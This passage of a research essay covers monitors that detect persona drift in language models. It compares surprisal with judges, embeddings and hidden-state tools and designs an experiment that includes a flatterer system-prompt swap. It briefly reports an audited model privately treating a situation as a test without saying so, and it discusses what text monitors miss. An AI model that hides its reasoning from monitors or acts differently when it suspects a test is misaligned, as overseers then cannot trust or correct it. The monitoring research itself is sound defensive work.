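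None of this evidence includes a false-positive rate on ordinary conversations, so nobody can yet say which monitor would raise the fewest false alarms for a given number of detections. Correlations can't replace that rate. For example, *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* presents a score for drift from the user's intent that correlates with human ratings at above 0.82, but the score can never fall as a conversation continues, so longer conversations will tend to score higher whether or not they drift.

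Companies that run their own models can also use much richer information than surprisal. Anthropic's interpretability team wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both deployment and training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) calls for better monitors that inspect hidden states directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates hidden states into text. One model writes a description of a hidden state, a second reconstructs the hidden state from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

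Such monitoring aims to find hidden misalignment of any kind, including but not limited to persona drift. Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Judges and embeddings would miss anything that doesn't appear in the text. Output probabilities contain somewhat more information than the text, but much less than the hidden states.

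A description can also show the operator what has changed. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that reminders triggered by a drift measurement worked better than reminders on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, while instructions that named the behaviour to correct reduced it by 87%. The 87% figure is probably too favourable, because the model that wrote these instructions saw the questionnaire items used to measure the outcome. Still, a surprisal alarm indicates only that something may have changed, and a simple timer might work as well for scheduling reminders.

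### A decisive experiment

To test whether surprisal adds anything, researchers would need an open model, such as Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues' code can also supply the Assistant Axis for both of these models. Researchers should sample at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, and record every probability. Otherwise they could mistake differences in sampling for differences in persona.

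The main data could be 2,000 stable conversations and 400 drifted ones, spread in the same proportions over 20 topics. Some topics should be emotional or philosophical, since stable conversations about recipes would make the test too easy. All conversations should have the same number of turns, and reply lengths should match across the two groups. People would label drift by comparing each reply with several that the same model gave to the same message in a fresh conversation. They wouldn't know which reply came from the original conversation or see any monitor's score. At least three people should label each conversation, because if a fifth of those labelled as drifted were stable, even a perfect monitor would appear to miss 20% of them.

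In a second set of conversations, the software would replace the tutor's system prompt with a flatterer's at a random turn, while the monitors continue to use the tutor's. This gives an exact onset without changing the topic. In a matching control set, the topic would change at a random turn and the prompt would stay the same. Even plain excess surprisal might detect the prompt swap, because the reply is generated under one prompt and scored under another. If it fails to, it is very unlikely to detect natural drift.

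For every reply, the researchers would record surprisal, entropy, the difference from the reference context and the log odds on a balanced set of fixed probes. The baselines would be reply length, turn number, embedding distance, an AI judge, the Assistant Axis and a content filter that reads both sides of the conversation.

Each monitor would be allowed to flag 1% of stable conversations. The researchers should set its threshold on ten topics, test it on the other ten, and then swap the halves. With 2,000 stable conversations, a true rate of 1% would produce about 20 false alarms, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. They should also count false alarms by topic and check whether the monitor flags conversations in the control set, where only the topic changes.

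The main comparison would be between a classifier that uses all the baselines and one that also uses the surprisal measures. Suppose the second catches 45 drifted conversations that the first misses, and misses 15 that the first catches. Over 400 conversations, that is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.7, which would be good evidence that surprisal improves detection. The researchers should repeat the comparison without the Assistant Axis for operators who lack access to hidden states.

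Evaluations should report separately on conversations that end in a harmful reply with no earlier alarm from the content filter. For these conversations, only alarms before the harmful reply would count. On mathematical grounds, excess surprisal will probably do no better than chance on natural drift, and fixed probes will probably do best among the surprisal measures. If the probes don't outperform reply length and turn number on unfamiliar topics, there would be little reason to use surprisal as a persona monitor.
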